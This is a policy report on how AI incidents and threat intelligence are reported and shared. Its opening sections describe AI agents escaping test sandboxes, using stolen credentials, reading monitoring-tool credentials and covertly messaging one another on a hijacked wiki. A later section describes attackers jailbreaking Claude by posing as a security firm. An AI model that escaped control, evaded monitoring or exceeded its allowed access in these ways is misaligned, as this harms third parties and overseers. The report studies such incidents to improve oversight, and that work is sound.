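OpenAI had enough information to act before any reporting law applied. The company accepts in its report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. This supports the Forum's point about capacity, since the alert reached people who could have stopped the test, but they misjudged it.

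The case also shows that sharing information about an incident can help other developers find similar ones. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three Claude models had escaped in a similar way, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. The disclosure probably prompted this review. If OpenAI had privately told other developers in late May that its models were reaching the internet, Anthropic might have checked its own tests two months earlier.

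In July, CIRCIA's rule was not final and New York's law had not taken effect. California's law was in force, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it covered the Hugging Face breach. Only the law's deception category could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information, but they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but this test was meant to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably would not apply. The hardest condition to meet is a materially greater risk of catastrophe, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

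They wrote this in July, before OpenAI reported in August that the agents had also read stored credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the June alert. That could help show an attempt to subvert monitoring, although reading credentials is not in itself deception. More broadly, a company would have to investigate an incident thoroughly to know whether it had to report it, but the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. Even a compulsory report would contain little more than the date and a short summary.

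The EU's reporting duty fit the breach better. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach, which it attributes mostly to an internal research model that it never released. Article 55 applies once a developer has put a model on the market, so an escape involving only unreleased models would be a harder case. This gap is serious because Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

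### What the European Commission has asked

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later named security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models as topics. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

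Virkkunen did not name the companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office judged that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. If the report is correct, it directly supports the case that regulators need powers to compel answers.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that in October the European Commission asked the two companies for more detail about the breaches, including whether the agents had entered the systems of any organisations based in the EU. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*,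 in force since 10 August, sets out how it can obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

The main legal question is whether the Act's exemption for research covers the incidents at the two companies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because the incidents happened during testing.

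### Which channel should carry a near miss

In spring 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it to leave messages for one another. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had had roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)).

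The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the case does not fit neatly into the EU code's categories. It would probably fall outside the state laws too. OpenAI nevertheless sent the Commission an incident report. On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed this but would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

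OpenAI responded differently to RubyGems, a security incident that came to light around the same time. The Commission knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The two incidents may have differed in severity, but the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Forum expects a vague definition to lead to inconsistent reporting.

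The Forum would handle near misses through voluntary sharing. That would get technical details quickly to other developers, whose agents might behave in the same way, without a regulator first having to decide whether posts on an abandoned wiki count as a serious incident. But the Forum's sharing agreement began with six companies and does not yet include governments, and the owner of an affected website would learn nothing from it. Voluntary disclosure was also slow in this case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters's finding that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

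A better arrangement would probably have the developer send the technical details to other developers at once, alert the website's owner, and then include the event in a periodic summary for the regulator. Arnold and Llerena's proposal for combined, anonymous reports would suit the summary, since a near miss seldom requires government action within days. The EU's reporting template already has room for near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident, and a near miss may never lead to one.

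OpenAI wrote in September that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing information about such incidents, and promised a framework within weeks (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). A framework can only cover incidents that someone notices, and OpenAI's monitoring had not caught the agents on the wiki.

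## Passing on what is known about attackers

Threat intelligence, like an incident report, begins when someone notices suspicious activity. In a hypothetical case, monitoring software at an AI developer flags an account whose owner has spent a night asking a model to list the login pages of forty hospitals and write a script that tries stolen passwords on them. The requests look criminal to an investigator, but hospitals also pay security firms to test them with attacks like this, so the investigator checks how the owner paid, which internet addresses the account connects from, and whether other accounts use the same addresses. Several do, and the owner of one has asked for help copying patient records to a server abroad, so the company closes all the accounts.

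The group may still have working passwords, and it could resume its attacks within an hour using another company's model. Stopping it elsewhere depends on what the investigator does with the findings.

### From a closed account to a blocked connection

The investigator has to decide what to leave out. The requests may contain patients' data, and the accounts may be in the names of people whose identities the criminals stole. The wording that persuaded the model to help presents an information hazard, which is a risk that spreading true information will help someone cause harm. The investigator can still share the address of the server abroad, the addresses the accounts connected from, and a fingerprint of the script. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files give the same string, and changing a single character gives a different one.

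The investigator then marks the information to show how widely it may be shared. Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
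| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own. People follow them mainly because those who ignore them stop receiving information. Strict labels can keep warnings from organizations that need them. If the investigator chooses AMBER+STRICT, a security firm that looks after thirty small clinics can use the warning on its own network but can't pass it to the clinics.

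The investigator writes the findings in Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard format that software can use. A STIX indicator consists mainly of a pattern to search for and a date from which it is valid, with an optional expiry date. The pattern for an internet address looks like `[ipv4-addr:value = '198.51.100.7']`. Other STIX records describe attackers, malicious programs and methods. Links between records can show, for example, that an address belongs to a campaign. A companion standard, TAXII, sets out how one computer fetches these records from another.

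Software at a subscribing hospital fetches the new indicators and compares them with the hospital's connection log. If one of the hospital's machines has contacted the server abroad, a technician disconnects the machine and investigates. If none has, the hospital can block the address. Blocking carries some risk, because criminals rent servers from the same companies as everyone else, and the address might later be assigned to a supplier the hospital needs. The hospital can also let the developer know that the warning was useful by sending back a "sighting", a STIX record that it has seen the indicator.

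A clinic with one part-time technician will do none of this. The UK's NCSC has a free service, Early Warning, that takes over most of the work. An organisation registers its IP addresses and domain names once, and the NCSC alerts it if any of them appear in the agency's threat feeds.

### Why misuse of a model makes poor indicators

An address or a fingerprint is a good indicator because it means the same thing on every network. An AI developer's best evidence is usually text, which lacks this property. Someone who wants a model to test stolen passwords can ask in many ways and in any language, so a search for the exact words would miss nearly all of these requests. The same words could come from a hospital's own technician. In the example, the investigator became suspicious because of the sequence of requests and the number of hospitals, and neither fits in a search pattern. The account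 name is little help to other developers, since its owner will register with them under a different one.

STIX records can contain free text, so an investigator could include a prompt or a description of an attacking group's habits. A hospital's software can't act on that text, and the hospital doesn't see what people type into a developer's model. Another developer can see what its own customers type, but it would need a person, or a model trained for the job, to judge whether they are behaving similarly.

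Descriptions of attackers' behaviour still stay useful for longer than file fingerprints or network addresses. The security analyst David Bianco made this point in 2013 with his "pyramid of pain". Attackers can change a file's fingerprint in seconds and move to a new address fairly easily, but changing how they work takes real effort. AI makes fingerprints even less useful. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the written version of Meserole's June testimony, describes malware that calls a general-purpose model while it is running and has the model write harmful functions on demand. Two victims might then never have the same code on their machines. However, the malware has to reach a model somehow, and if it calls a commercial one, the developer can see the requests. The account the malware uses may therefore matter more than its fingerprint.

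### The agreement between developers

Developers can use each other's prompts and behavioural descriptions, and the main channel for exchanging them is the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. Lawyers and technical experts from the member companies spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025). Before that, the Forum had tried the idea on a small scale by notifying researchers at other companies when Anthropic was publishing ways around models' safeguards or OpenAI was publishing reports on misuse.

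The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is behind them, how they do it, and ordinary cyber indicators.
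- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out advanced cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use what they learn only for nine purposes listed by the Frontier Model Forum, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards, planning incident response, and training models to close known safety gaps. The limits presumably address the problem in Ding's model, where warnings reveal a laboratory's progress. A company that hears that a rival's model has become good at breaking into networks is allowed to build a test for that skill but not to use the warning for product research, though it would be hard for anyone outside the company to check.

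These rules are better suited to defending AI models than hospitals. A criminal who tricks a model into attacking a hospital has manipulated the model, so developers can probably tell one another about the trick. But all nine permitted uses concern the security of AI or of the member's own systems, and none covers warning an operator. A developer can presumably still warn a hospital about something the developer found itself, but it is less clear whether it could pass on a rival's finding. The hospital is not a party to the agreement.

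In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum called the first year's results promising and credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but it didn't say how many items were shared or give an example of one company's warning stopping an attacker at another. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found the details of implementation and use unclear, and the later documents only partly clarify them.

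The clearest reported use of the Forum is commercial. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to exchange information about attempts to distil their models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). US agencies have since accused several Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The incentive to free-ride is weak here because a copier who learns from all three companies' models hurts all three. Success would show that the legal and technical systems for sharing information work, but it would be weaker evidence that the companies would share as readily when the only victim is a water company.

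In May the exchange was still a pilot among members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies and later to build channels with governments.

### The government's channel

A US developer that wants to reach operators can go through CISA. The agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) explains how companies can voluntarily send CISA information about AI-related attacks and flaws through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which the agency and companies plan and respond together.

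CISA's checklist partly solves the format problem. It has places for addresses, domain names and fingerprints, and for the model's name and version, the platforms and tools connected to it, the hostile prompt, and the part of the model's answer that shows the attack worked. Senders say how confident they are, and whether they saw the activity themselves or heard about it from someone else. They can describe an attacker's methods using two public catalogues of techniques, MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, the second of which covers attacks on AI systems. Senders can submit an incomplete checklist, which is sensible because they may know only part of what happened.

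After receiving a report, CISA checks it, removes identifying details and combines it with information from other sources. It may then warn victims, publish an alert, share ways of detecting the attack, or work with others to disrupt the attacker's servers. In the hospital example, this step would probably matter most, since CISA could contact all forty hospitals, while the developer might not know whom to call.

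The playbook has two important gaps. First, CISA excludes AI safety issues, such as risks to human life and health, from the playbook's scope, so a developer whose customer seems to be planning a biological attack would apparently have to report it another way. Second, the 2015 sharing act, which protects companies that share cyber threat information, covers AI-related information only if it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. An address would usually qualify, but a description of a customer's odd conversations might not, even though it could be more useful.

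### How warnings reach operators

Most operators get their warnings from an ISAC. These bodies know which machines their members use and can leave out irrelevant warnings, which a developer or a national agency can't easily do. Denise Anderson, who runs Health-ISAC, said in its *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* that sharing succeeds only if people see value in what they receive. Her organisation was looking at whether AI could distribute alerts faster and gather public information for its daily reports. She also chairs the National Council of ISACs, which was considering a working group on AI for all sectors.

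The water industry shows how much an ISAC's usefulness depends on its members' own security. *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* (Starks, 2026) reports that WaterISAC's director, Tom Dobbins, named the sector's biggest weaknesses as control equipment exposed to the internet, insecure connections through the contractors who install it, and poor basic security at smaller utilities. WaterISAC responded by trying to share threat information faster. This helps utilities that can act on a warning the same day, but it does not take exposed equipment off the internet.

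AI developers now provide some of the help directly. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security started a pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments and bodies that serve them, such as the Multi-State ISAC. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), many local governments have fewer than five security staff, and the federal government has changed its support for the Multi-State ISAC. If the pilot works, it would help organizations that receive good threat indicators but often don't use them.

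What members will share depends partly on who else is present. In May 2026, eight US telecommunications companies, including AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Comcast, founded a private ISAC called C2 ISAC. The industry's older ISAC, which dates from 1984, sits inside CISA. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's security chief and a board member of the new group, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies had hesitated to give the older one sensitive data and had held back seemingly minor observations that turned out to be part of bigger attacks. He said companies can be "a little more raw and early" in what they share when no officials are present.

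Salt Typhoon is a Chinese espionage operation against telecommunications networks. The FBI says it has run since at least 2019, and Washington Technology's *Telecom firms form new cyber information-sharing group* (2026) found no clear public sign that the hackers are completely out of those networks. The information-sharing group's founders say that responding to Salt Typhoon made them want to talk to one another directly.

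Clancy also gave an example of why tracing an attack can require two companies' records. Criminals use SIM boxes, devices that hold many phone cards, to send spam calls and messages that are hard to block. T-Mobile could find a box on its own network, but the server controlling it might be on a competitor's. After T-Mobile told other companies how to recognize SIM boxes, they found and blocked some on their own networks. This is one company's account, and it includes no figures.

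C2 ISAC still plans to pass its useful findings to federal agencies, and its members will also stay in the older body. Companies will talk freely first, and the government will receive an edited version later. This delay seems acceptable if companies would otherwise say nothing, but it would be a serious drawback in an attack that unfolds within hours.

European operators have similar groups. The EU's NIS2 directive requires member states to make sure operators can exchange threat information voluntarily. Many do so with MISP, free software that began in the Belgian military and is now developed under the lead of Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL.

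### The promised AI-ISAC

None of these bodies was designed to connect AI developers with operators across all industries. To fill this gap, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC together with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

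The government's AI information-sharing center does not appear to be running. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen told Cybersecurity Dive that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. The memo contained several options, and the government was still looking for the right balance between official and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen worried that the center would duplicate private groups, or that a poor design would drive companies to set up a parallel one. Telecommunications companies set up their own three months later. By early December the government had not announced a launch.

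Membership is just as unsettled. AI companies would presumably form the core, exchanging information and briefing the government, which would then warn operators. *AI Integrity* recommends a two-way exchange between frontier developers and national security agencies, so that developers also learn which foreign services are targeting them. Both descriptions leave unclear whether a hospital or a small software company could join, and what would happen with developers of open-weight models.

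A private organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC, which causes some confusion. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a webinar for October of that year and promised round-the-clock intelligence for all critical infrastructure sectors. The speakers included former Department of Homeland Security officials, but the organisation seems to be separate from the one in the Action Plan.

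In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which leading AI developers and providers of essential services share software flaws that AI has found. Developers of open models take part, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group connects the right parties, but it covers software flaws, not the people exploiting them. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA, the agency operators know best, had no visible role in it. CISA was still missing a month later, and experts told Geller that this could hamper the force's work with operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

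A reasonable alternative to building the AI-ISAC is to share information about frontier models through existing channels. Meserole recommended this to Congress because using relationships that people already trust is faster than starting an institution, though he runs one of those channels and so is not a neutral judge. *AI Security Priorities*, the work of more than 20 leaders and experts, ranked dedicated systems for sharing information and incidents second in importance among all the measures it considered, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. The weakness in Meserole's position is that the Forum's members talk to one another and the ISACs talk to operators, but the only established route between the two groups runs through an agency that the White House has been leaving out.

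### Two attacks seen from opposite ends

How much a developer can contribute depends on where in the attack the AI is used. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, details the Chinese campaign that misused Claude. Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They told Claude it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test, and split the job into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions per target.

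Anthropic could see the targets, methods and mistakes, such as Claude reporting passwords that did not work. Over about ten days the company mapped the operation, closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some victims may have learned of the attack only from Anthropic, a company they might have had no dealings with.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's public report for containing no addresses or fingerprints. An operator who read it learned that such attacks were possible but had nothing to search for. Anthropic may have given these details to victims and agencies privately. The attackers also relied largely on common, freely available hacking tools, so the most distinctive thing about the campaign was how they directed the model, which operators' software can't look for.

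Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, as The Record reported in November. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that hijacking the tool was the only new element of the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI.

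A developer would have had much less evidence to work with in this case. Requests from a hijacked tool come from a genuine customer's account and usual addresses, and probably concern the customer's usual business, so there is no suspicious new user to investigate. Binance was better placed to notice because it knew what the tool was supposed to do and could see the job interviews, the tool's behaviour and the money leaving. The most useful intelligence from a case like this is how the hackers took control of the tool, and the victim has to pass it to other companies with similar tools and to the model's developer. Most of the new channels between developers are designed for information that starts with the developers themselves.

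Ordinary indicators are still useful after a theft. After the same group stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, the FBI published the blockchain addresses that held the funds and asked exchanges to block transactions from those addresses.

### When attackers run the model themselves

Both cases leave some record with someone who has reason to report it. But the Forum's agreement, even if it worked perfectly, could completely miss an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately. The model's developer can't see how the attacker is using it and has no account to close. A jailbreak warning from another company doesn't help either, because the attacker can retrain the model to remove its safeguards instead of using a jailbreak.

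Attackers are a little easier to observe when they rent hardware. A cloud company knows who is paying for its machines and may notice if one of them is scanning thousands of hospitals, but it does not normally read what a customer's model writes. When access to commercial models is illegally resold, the developer sees the requests, but they arrive mixed together under the reseller's accounts, and the developer learns little about who was behind any one request by closing those accounts.

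The remaining evidence is the trace the attack leaves on its way to the victim and inside the victim's network. This makes the old formats more useful, because an attack with an open model still comes from some address and leaves files behind, and operators' software can search for both. The FBI's list of ARTEX addresses is intelligence of this kind, but it comes later than what a developer can see on its own model. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic could watch the attackers choose targets. With an open model, the first warning is usually an intrusion attempt against one organisation, and everyone else's protection depends on that organisation noticing and reporting it.

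How much developers see of attacks will depend on the quality of open models. As long as attackers get much better results from commercial models, developers will see a good share of the serious attacks. If open models become good enough for most purposes, developers will see only the careless and the most ambitious attackers, and operators' own records will matter more again.

### Evidence that sharing works

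Researchers have had more than a decade to study the exchange of ordinary indicators, and the results are mixed. The largest government effort in the US is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that distributes indicators in STIX. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, started it in 2016. A 2024 audit by the department's inspector general found that use of AIS to share indicators had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that the number of participants was at its lowest since 2017. The auditors also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, and could not work out what the service cost.

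CISA attributed the fall mainly to one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns. The drop therefore shows that a system with many members can depend almost entirely on one, much as Varian's analysis of free-riding would predict, and not that hundreds of companies lost interest at once. Volume was a poor measure of success even when it was higher. An earlier audit by the inspector general found that most AIS indicators came with too little context for recipients to know how to respond. These figures describe AIS as it was four years ago.

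Other studies have found little overlap between sources of threat intelligence. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file fingerprints, and found that most had little in common even when they claimed to cover the same kind of threat. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen, Egbers and colleagues, 2020) compared data from two leading commercial vendors on 22 groups of attackers that both were tracking. On average, only 2.5 to 4% of the indicators overlapped, depending on their type.

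Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 indicators for a group, and 40 appear on both lists. If each list were an independent random sample of all the indicators the group uses, this overlap would suggest that each vendor had found about 4% of them. The group would then have about 1,000 × 1,000 / 40 = 25,000 indicators, and the two vendors together would know of fewer than 2,000. This estimate is too high because real vendors have different customers in different countries, which makes their lists overlap less than random samples would. Even so, such a small overlap is hard to reconcile with either vendor seeing most of what a group does.

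Low overlap between sources is a reason to pool them, because each adds something new. But it also means that a hospital that subscribes to one more feed may still miss most of an attacker's addresses, and the indicators it gains may not be useful. None of these studies measured whether a recipient stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

In 2020, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to collect and publish malicious web domains that exploited the pandemic. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat, Foremski and colleagues, 2022) tracked the coalition's data and found that most of it came from existing industry sources. The coalition's automatic quality check accepted a domain only if established security tools had already flagged it as suspicious, which kept false alarms low but rejected many of the members' own discoveries. Only 1.4 to 3.6% of the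 published domains were related to COVID-19.

Within that small part, however, existing detection systems recognised only 25% of the domains when the coalition listed them, compared with 58% for the list as a whole. The volunteers added most where they stuck to the subject they had come together for. AI developers would probably also add most by concentrating on what only they can see, such as how attackers direct a model and which accounts belong together, and leaving lists of addresses to the many organisations that already publish them. They would also need a better quality check than the coalition's, because a new way of misusing a model is unlikely to be in anyone's database.

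## Getting AI-found software flaws fixed

A warning about an attacker's network addresses is useful only until the attacker switches to new ones. Fixing the flaw the attacker relies on stops everyone who would exploit it, including attackers nobody has noticed. AI models have become very good at finding such flaws, and the main difficulty now is getting them fixed.

Once a flaw is found, someone has to validate it by reproducing the problem and judging how serious it is. A maintainer then writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Everyone who runs the software has to receive the patch and install it. An operator who hasn't installed a published patch may be in more danger than before its release, because attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw is.

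Claude Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that, according to Techzine, billions of devices use. The model built a working attack that forged the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to run a copy of a bank's website that looked genuine to customers. wolfSSL's maintainers patched the library, but owners of devices that contain it usually have to wait for the manufacturer to include the new version in an update.

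### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means privately reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, then publishing it once a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. Immediate publication would reveal the flaw to attackers before anyone had a defence, but if it stayed secret permanently, the maintainer would have little reason to hurry and users would have little reason to install the update.

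In July 2026, agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance on how this should work, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The usual sequence is as follows:

1. The software's supplier publishes a policy that tells researchers where to send reports and what testing it allows, and promises not to take legal action against those who follow it in good faith.
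2. A researcher sends a private report, ideally with a small demonstration that the flaw is real.
3. The supplier replies within a set time, such as two or three business days, and assesses how dangerous the flaw is.
4. The supplier writes a fix, lets the researcher check it, and looks for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in its code.
5. The supplier releases the fix with a public advisory and a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw its own number.

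The period of secrecy before a flaw is published is called an embargo. The agencies warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently. They also warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. They advise against silent fixes, in which a supplier repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because customers are far less likely to install an update without knowing why it matters.

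A coordinator can step in when a researcher can't reach the supplier or the flaw affects many products. Open Charge Alliance's slides *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describe how CISA's analysts do this. They check that the flaw is new, open a case, and connect the researcher with the supplier through the online system VINCE. They then ask the supplier to validate the researcher's claims, and a laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary.

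The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to have a disclosure policy. The US directive on the subject applies only to federal civilian agencies.

AI developers now find enough software flaws to need their own disclosure rules. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day deadline for flaws Anthropic reports before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, maintainers will have 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise. For example, if Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 1 February 2027, it will normally publish on 3 March, or when the maintainer releases a fix if that is earlier. If the maintainer hasn't replied by 16 February, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting the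 flaw, the target deadline is seven days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 more days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers have similar models, because a flaw that one model can find may not stay secret for 90 days. They are harder on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers with other jobs. The policy is meant to offset this by pacing reports to what maintainers can handle, but while a report is delayed, Anthropic knows about a flaw that it hasn't yet reported to the person who could fix it.

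### Where the work piles up

Language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The best public record of what happens to the flaws they find is a dashboard covering Anthropic's scans of open-source software, many of them part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for 2 November:

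| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Roughly 28,000 possible flaws had apparently not been sent to the outside firms or a maintainer. Anthropic had not reported about 4,000 others that had passed review. Some of these were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic accepts that many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

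By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws that did reach them. The share in May was about one in sixteen, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws (quoted in Openwall, 2026). But the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The share patched will probably rise, because some of the reports were only days old in November. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May.

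The security firm VulnCheck judges the record much more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger showed another 4,866 findings reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

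The ledger lists 217 fixes, but Anthropic's own total is 629, and the reason for the gap isn't clear. In September, VulnCheck found 202 fixes in the ledger, when Anthropic's stated total was 421. The ledger has since gained 15 fixes while Anthropic's total has risen by 208, which suggests that fixes are added to the ledger late or left out. Either way, most of the flaws remain unpatched.

VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which is less fair because the larger number counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger also omits flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. The public figures may therefore understate the project's benefits considerably, but nobody outside those companies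 can tell by how much.

VulnCheck's complaint about validation is stronger. The outside firms had not checked about 63% of the reports that reached maintainers, although some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service launched in October for projects that opt in, may shift more of this checking to maintainers. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

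That rejection rate is compatible with the 94% of reviewed findings that the security firms confirmed as real, because the firms' figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those in code an attacker could hardly ever reach. AI has made it easier to tell a real bug from an imaginary one, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the bug matters in that program.

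Maintainers could also use AI to write the patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex, high-impact flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Such patches are dangerous because people stop looking at a flaw they think is fixed. Six hard cases are a small sample, and both models have successors, so current models may well do better.

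### How many flaws attackers use

The increase in reported flaws extends far beyond one company's scans. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to AI, though only 442 of the records, about 0.5%, credit Anthropic. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June. In October it published 1,415, and attackers had already exploited one of those flaws, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

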